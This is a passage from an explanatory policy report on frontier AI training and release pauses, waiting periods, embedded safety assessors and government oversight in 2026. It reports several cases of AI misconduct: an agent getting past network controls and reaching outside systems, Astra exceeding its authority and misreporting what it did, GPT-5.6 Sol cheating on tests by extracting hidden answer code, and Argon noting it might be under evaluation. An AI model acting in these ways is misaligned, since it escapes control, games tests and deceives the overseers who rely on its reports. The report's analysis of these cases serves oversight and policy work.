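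OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and testing of its most capable models. News reports gave different reasons. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause to agents' unexpected activity on government websites, and Beaumont also placed it after OpenAI disclosed such cases. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) cites OpenAI's incident report, which links the pause to the agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. That explanation fits the dates better, since the pause began that day.

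OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause therefore depended on evidence instead of a date, but OpenAI did not say how it would measure that confidence. It resumed after 11 days.

#### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines on what a safety case for training should contain, grouped under technical safeguards, operational practice and investigations of misalignment incidents. Investigations matter because a proper one might have caught a warning in May, when an agent used a message board.

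A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because staff can't yet test the finished model. They have to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet and whose abilities will change during the run. OpenAI's call for documentation before a run *continues* suggests that staff could stop at intervals, test a saved copy of the model, and go on only if the original argument still held. OpenAI accepts that such a safety case may not be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

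*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, opposes relying on safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe, to slow AI development. Its co-author Eli Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he writes that decisions to block training or release will involve contested judgements, given the state of risk assessment science. A regulator could check a cap by counting chips and hours, but to check a safety case it would have to decide whether the argument was convincing. But a cap would slow safe research as well as dangerous research unless it made exceptions.

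### Did Anthropic pause training or releases?

Anthropic both delayed training and paused general releases, but the widely reported six-week delay applies only to training. Reports began to confuse the two on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about slowing AI development. ABC News reported a delay in training, while Eadicicco reported a pause in general releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a release delay, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also presented the news as a release pause.

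Besides pausing general releases, Anthropic has delayed two earlier stages of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that the company delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

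Amodei's main reasons for delaying training were to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure doesn't show how many of the issues could have exposed a model to theft, but the work addresses a risk that withholding a model from the public does not reduce.

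Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. In the comments under StanislavKrym's post, a user called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one set of models and would use the time and computers for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving capabilities to safety, which is itself a sacrifice. Both could be right. Delaying pre-training is a smaller sacrifice if the company can use the same computers for other useful work, and outsiders can't see how Anthropic used them.

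Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated this. The delay could put Anthropic behind its competitors but make little difference to when AI becomes dangerous, because the company's other research continues and so does everyone else's. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day.

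In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He still considers a complete halt impossible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. Lifland disagrees, because he thinks learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

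### A waiting period before a model builds its successor

Amodei also proposed a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. AI companies already use models for routine parts of this work, such as writing code to filter training data. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei says this isn't possible yet but may be soon.

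He suggests that the law require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could later make the period substantially longer. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself after it trains each model that advances the frontier. The rule covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, so during the wait staff could still test the new model or use it for safety research, and they would keep using the older model to build the next one.

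That last point means a 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days. Suppose the older model makes research *a* times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it *b* times as fast. If the company has to use the older model for *w* more days, it loses *w* × (*b* − *a*) days' worth of unaided research. It then makes up that work at the new speed, so the delay is

*w* × (*b* − *a*) / *b* = *w* × (1 − *a*/*b*)

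If the older model doubles the speed of research, the delay for one generation of models is:

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 3 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 6 times | 9.3 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The downside of waiting is small when the new model is only slightly better and largest when the model is a big jump, which is when people most need time to examine it. This is a good feature of the proposal, but the calculation leaves out a lot, such as the time that training and experiments take no matter how capable the model is.

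Using a more detailed forecasting model, Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. He stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. For the longer wait, he generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, and only for models that advance the frontier.

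Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes that AI might need six more generations once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days at most. If each new model made research one and a half times as fast as the last, the total delay would be only 28 days by the formula above.

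Anthropic chose a much shorter wait than Amodei recommends for everyone, presumably because its competitors have not promised to wait. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, while a law would impose the same wait on all of them, at least within one country. Anthropic's trial could still show whether the rule works in practice, which is partly why Lifland values it.

A law that made companies wait before using a new model for capability research would need careful wording. Unless it compared each model with a fixed earlier one, a company could improve a model in many small steps, none large enough to start a new wait. Capability research is also hard to separate from other work, since a model that tidies up the company's code during the wait will make its researchers faster too. Someone would have to read the logs to check whether staff had complied.

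### Keeping the strongest models inside

Mills reports a debate about whether companies should permanently stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally, offering the public products for business, science or mathematics instead. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Everyone can use the theorem without access to the model.

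Withholding a model works well when outsiders can check its results, and it keeps a dangerous tool away from criminals. A company might also use its best model to find flaws in other people's software and tell them how to fix it.

Withholding a model from the public would give a few companies a great deal of power. A company with sole access to the best model for finding flaws would know about weaknesses in everyone else's systems and could decide whom to tell first. It could compete with its own customers using tools they couldn't buy. It would also choose which diseases or scientific problems the model worked on. If the model sped up AI research as well, the company's lead could grow with each generation, while legislators and the public judged AI by the weaker models they were allowed to see.

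Unequal access also makes it harder for people to secure their software. Willison argues that the Hugging Face incident is the strongest evidence of this yet. Hugging Face had to defend itself against a model it could not have used to test its own defences. A limited release to defenders would reduce this problem without giving attackers the model too.

Keeping a model inside the company makes sense temporarily, while the company tests it or gives others time to repair their systems. It works poorly as a permanent policy, because it concentrates power and still leaves the dangers of theft, testing, staff use and faster research. The case for it is weakest for the models that worried Axios's sources. If a company can't control a model well enough to sell it, its employees' trustworthiness isn't enough reason to let them use it, because the danger comes from the model.

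## Should one company's verdict be trusted, and who can overrule it?

A company deserves more trust when it says its model is dangerous than when it says its model is safe, because calling it dangerous usually delays income, while calling it safe lets the company start selling. In the United States, no outside body has to approve a release, although the federal government can ask for a delay, and OpenAI accepted one in June 2026. In the European Union, the European Commission has had the power to restrict a model's access to the market since August 2026.

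### The case against self-judgement

The company writes the test, decides what score would be worrying, marks the result and profits if it can release the model. This can bias the verdict without anyone cheating. When a score looks alarming, staff have good reason to look for a fault in the test, and they will sometimes find one. A reassuring score gets less scrutiny, so test faults that make a model look safe are more likely to go unnoticed.

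A company may also release a model too early even if it judges the danger correctly, because it would not bear all the harm. Suppose that skipping another month of tests would earn it an extra $1 billion but add a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the world $5 trillion. That risk amounts to an expected loss of $5 billion for the world. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, say $500 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, which is less than the $1 billion it would earn by skipping the tests.

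expected loss to the company = 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

expected loss to the world = 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

The company gains by skipping the tests, but the world as a whole loses unless customers benefit by more than $4 billion from having the model a month sooner. These figures are invented, but in any disaster big enough to bankrupt the company that caused it, the world loses more than the company does.

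Competition makes this worse, since a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Even if every company is careful, one company's mistake can be enough to harm the public. If five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. The companies use similar tests, so their mistakes probably overlap, which would make the real figure lower than 41 per cent but still higher than any one company's 10 per cent.

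Outsiders can't easily catch such a mistake, because they rarely see the raw test records. They have to judge the decision from what the company publishes.

OpenAI's directors face a legal limit on pursuing profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, the most important concession is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. But the rule applies to the directors, while the chief executive or a designated person decides on releases. It would also be hard to enforce, because OpenAI's mission is to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and a director could sincerely argue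 that an early release does that.

The companies can reasonably reply that their staff know the models best and that a regulator might know too little to decide well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, although he now favours regulation. OpenAI also points out that it has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams assessed deception, cyberattack and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. But their results supplemented OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI still decided whether to release the model.

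### Is "too dangerous to release" advertising?

Some critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post about the government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, calls the restrictions in some ways "a coup for the AI industry". It argues that if the government thinks a product is too powerful for people to have, the product will seem more valuable once it goes on sale.

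Companies are accused of exaggerating how dangerous their models are, and also of playing down the danger to get them released. A company could do both by exaggerating what its model can do and then exaggerating how well it has the model under control.

Some of the 2026 holds look like good publicity. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available 13 days after announcing it, and OpenAI started releasing Astra two days after giving it the highest rating in its framework. Both companies could tell customers that their model was powerful enough to need special handling.

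Other decisions are hard to explain as marketing. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done, which would not help sell a model meant to work unsupervised. It also stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got past its network controls. When the government asked it to restrict GPT-5.6, OpenAI objected publicly and tried to release the model to everyone within weeks.

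The Astra hold also slowed work inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this could be the first time a leading AI company has committed to slowing progress on its own model because of cyber risks. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". A delay like this costs money because expensive computers and researchers do less work that leads to a product. Outsiders can't tell how much this one cost OpenAI, which had other models to sell in the meantime.

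Outsiders can also check some claims about ability. OpenAI reported the zero-days Astra found in V8 to V8's maintainers, who would have noticed if the flaws weren't real. Claims about safeguards are harder to check, so if the companies are exaggerating anything, it is more likely to be their control over the models than the models' skill. The desire for publicity may well affect how companies announce a hold, but it poorly explains the most expensive holds.

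### People who left

Employees see evidence that the public doesn't, so it matters when they lose confidence. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026) reports that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

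Outsiders can learn more about release decisions from Robinson's departure than from Coxon's warning, because the public relies on those safety reports to judge such decisions. Coxon warned about where the whole industry is heading, and a person can share that fear and still think the models on sale today are safe enough. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the same newsletter.

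Resignations are better evidence than anonymous complaints, because the person gives up a well-paid job and signs their name. They are still a poor measure of what most staff think, since nobody reports on the employees who were satisfied and stayed. Calling a culture "broken" also doesn't show which decisions it affected.

OpenAI also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise to let outside evaluators work inside it. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

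Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, went further on 8 October. His essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) urged safety-minded staff to quit. His advice is attractive because a company can gain credibility from careful employees whose recommendations it is free to ignore. But if they all quit, the people least worried about the next model would be left to judge it. Companies would judge their own models less well, and fewer employees would remain to report broken rules.

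### What outside testers can find

Companies have long let outsiders test a model shortly before release. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's full written reasoning. METR (2026) tried to measure how well the model handled software tasks, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

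That result is unflattering, and METR published it on the day OpenAI announced the model. However, METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. OpenAI deserves some credit for approving it, but readers can't know what METR would have added without those restrictions.

Outside testers don't share the company's motive to pass a model, but they have the same difficulty measuring it. Apollo Research found that Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models, but Argon's output also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident in the result. One output included a greeting to the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Argon also scored near the maximum, and above the human baselines, on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, so those tests couldn't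 measure the limit of that ability.

External evaluators also tend to arrive late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do its worst damage while the company is using it internally. Many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can discover those by questioning the model.

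### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

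| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems and some staff | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, to help monitor and correct training | The insides of models, through its own software | It writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
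| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what the monitors missed | Checkpoints, test and training records, and monitoring records | The first assessment covers a single run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

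Goodfire develops tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. Mowshowitz calls all four good choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks at OpenAI's offices, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

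If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI, and can then take the dispute to executives and the Board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report. These arrangements partly fix a weakness in OpenAI's internal procedure, under which the committee depends on reports from the leaders whose decisions it reviews.

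#### What they may publish

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information from its public report. Apollo Research has a similar arrangement, but Mowshowitz quotes a useful condition in it that bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can tell readers if the restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI turned down. Apollo describes this right to explain its limits as essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

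OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense if the finding is a way past a filter, which criminals could use the same day. It makes less sense if the finding is that a model deceives its users, since a warning would help users and give attackers very little.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Under the rule about employees, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds proof elsewhere. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also prevent the public from ever hearing about the monitor.

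Transluce's restriction on internal models leaves a larger gap. OpenAI's unreleased models caused the Hugging Face incident, and employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic have said that unreleased models worry them most. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but only the committee will read the findings.

#### What critics say

NPR reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees who have something awkward to report.

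OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users. But Apollo's right to complain in public worked. Without it, readers might have taken an inconclusive report as reassurance.

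None of the four can stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after announcing the programme, before Transluce's staff had started work. A contract could give an assessor a veto, but the company could decline to renew the contract or choose an assessor known to be lenient. A veto would be worth much more if someone the company couldn't dismiss held it.

### What governments can do now

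#### The United States and GPT-5.6

The federal government tests new models mainly by agreement. An executive order asks certain AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). An executive order is an instruction from the president, a much weaker basis for blocking a private company's product than a law passed by Congress.

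OpenAI was the first company to go through this kind of review before a launch. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and Altman had met with the White House in early June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to limit access to about 20 partners and approve each one. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, made the request. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

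OpenAI started the limited preview on 26 June. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the government had individually approved each partner. OpenAI described this more mildly, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses.

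The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, carried out the review. The commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director also took part. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions and that Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July (*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Axios, 2026).

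The limited preview lasted 13 days. That is a minor drawback if the changes made the model safer, but outsiders can't tell from Altman's description whether they did. The government also didn't have to publish a standard that the model had met. The review is therefore open to the same objection as the company's own verdict, because the public has to trust a judgement without seeing the evidence for it.

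The process was officially voluntary, but OpenAI did what the government asked even though it disagreed. A company that refuses can't be sure what will happen. The government had already forced Anthropic to suspend two public models that June, so it had ways to stop a model outside this process.

By August the administration had briefed some companies on a framework for future reviews. Axios reported that the companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would have access to their models. The framework relied on ideas such as "state of the art" and sufficient national risk without defining them. OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay on its own initiative.

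*Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the separate concern that an authoritarian government could use a pause to shape what models say about politics. The post gives no evidence that this happened to GPT-5.6. But officials who negotiate changes in private can't easily prove that they asked only for security changes, so publishing a list of the changes would help them as much as it would help the public.

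#### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The law covers unreleased models too, because developers must give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act has similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. Neither state has the power to approve models before release.

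These laws mostly require a company to state its rules and be truthful about them. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose in May, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The thresholds and halts in that second framework therefore remain largely the company's choice.

Amodei argues that disclosure was the right first step. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks Mythos Preview changed this and that it is now time for binding rules.

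#### The European Union

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, that is €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

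A company doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission would normally act after the model reached the market, when some of the harm might already have happened. Its authority over research is also disputed. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the tests in which agents attacked other companies. The Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Those cases may settle what the exemption covers.

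| Authority | Can it demand information? | Can it test a model? | Can it delay or ban a release? | Does this cover research and internal use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government, under the executive order | It can ask | Yes, if the company agrees | It can ask for a delay, as with GPT-5.6, but the order's process is voluntary | The process is about models heading for release |
| California | Yes | No | No | Yes, companies have to report on catastrophic risk from internal use |
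| New York, from January 2027 | Yes | No | No | In similar terms to California |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes | It can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, but doesn't approve it first | Disputed |

### Who should have the last word?

#### Approval, as for aircraft

Amodei proposes that the United States regulate frontier AI roughly as it regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

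The best argument for requiring outside approval is that the rule would apply to every company at once. A developer that waited for approval would not lose customers to a less careful one, at least within the United States, which would remove the usual excuse for releasing early. It would also mean that the people who evaluate a model don't profit from its release.

AI testers have no equivalent of the decades of crashes and well-understood physics that aircraft inspectors can draw on, and models keep reaching the top of the scale on their tests. A model's abilities can also change after approval, so an approval would need to expire or allow for retesting. Testers would also have to publish how confident they were.

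Delay could be the greatest problem with requiring a review before release. Amodei himself complains that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process in the United States and Europe. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so even a six-month review would leave the public with a model two generations old. It would also favour large companies, including Amodei's, that have the money to wait.

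#### A court order

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would set a much higher bar for the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, in wording that the company called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

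A court would protect companies and the public from arbitrary decisions. An administration that disliked a company's politics could not delay its products without showing evidence to an independent judge, and the company could respond. Nobody had that protection in the GPT-5.6 review. Amodei's proposal also calls for safeguards against political favouritism, though it doesn't require proof that a disaster is imminent.

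The drawback is that the government would have to prove a catastrophe was imminent. In August 2026 OpenAI knew only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. That was enough reason for OpenAI to act, but it would almost certainly not have proved that a catastrophe was imminent. By the time the government had such proof, the model might already be in use, or a thief might have copied its weights. The government would also depend on the company for most of its evidence.

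One possible compromise is to let an agency delay a model for a few weeks on its own authority and require a court's approval for anything longer. The agency could then act on a reasonable suspicion, but it would soon have to defend that suspicion in court to extend the delay. The judge could apply a lower standard of proof to a short delay than to a permanent ban.

#### A ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw AI systems that are far more capable than people or have certain "precursor" traits. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

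The strongest argument for a ban is that nobody yet knows how to show that such a system is safe. If no test is good enough, an agency that licenses these systems will only give false confidence. A ban on development would also address harm that happens before release. Requiring approval for a release, or getting a court order to block it, would not have stopped OpenAI's unreleased models from breaking into Hugging Face.

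It is hard to decide what to ban. A broad list of precursor traits covers useful systems that people already rely on, which is the objection in Reason's headline, while a narrow one lets a company build something equally dangerous that lacks one of the listed traits. Casar's narrower version has the same problem, because AI already writes much of the code that companies use to develop their next models. A national ban would also leave developers in other countries free to continue, unless their governments agreed to one too.

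#### The cost of blocking the wrong model

Anyone with the power to block models will sometimes block a safe one. Suppose an agency reviews 20 models a year, of which one is really too dangerous to release. Its tests catch a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10 per cent of the time. In an average year it will block

1 × 0.9 = 0.9 dangerous models and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 safe ones

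so about two-thirds of the models it blocks will be safe. The agency still does more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model would cost more than about 2.1 times as much as blocking a safe one, since 1.9 / 0.9 ≈ 2.1. A model that could help kill thousands of people easily meets that condition. One that makes an existing kind of fraud slightly easier might not.

The people harmed by wrongly blocking a model are hard to identify. They might include a patient whose treatment arrives a year late, or a hospital whose software still has a flaw that the model would have found. They won't know what they missed, whereas the victims of a dangerous model will be obvious. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have an incentive to block too much, the opposite of a company's financial incentive to release too much.

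The agency's mistakes would do less harm if it could order either a limited release or a complete block. Vetted doctors and security teams could keep using a safe model that had failed its test, and their experience would give the agency better evidence for the next review. A limited release would not help with a model that its own developers can't control.
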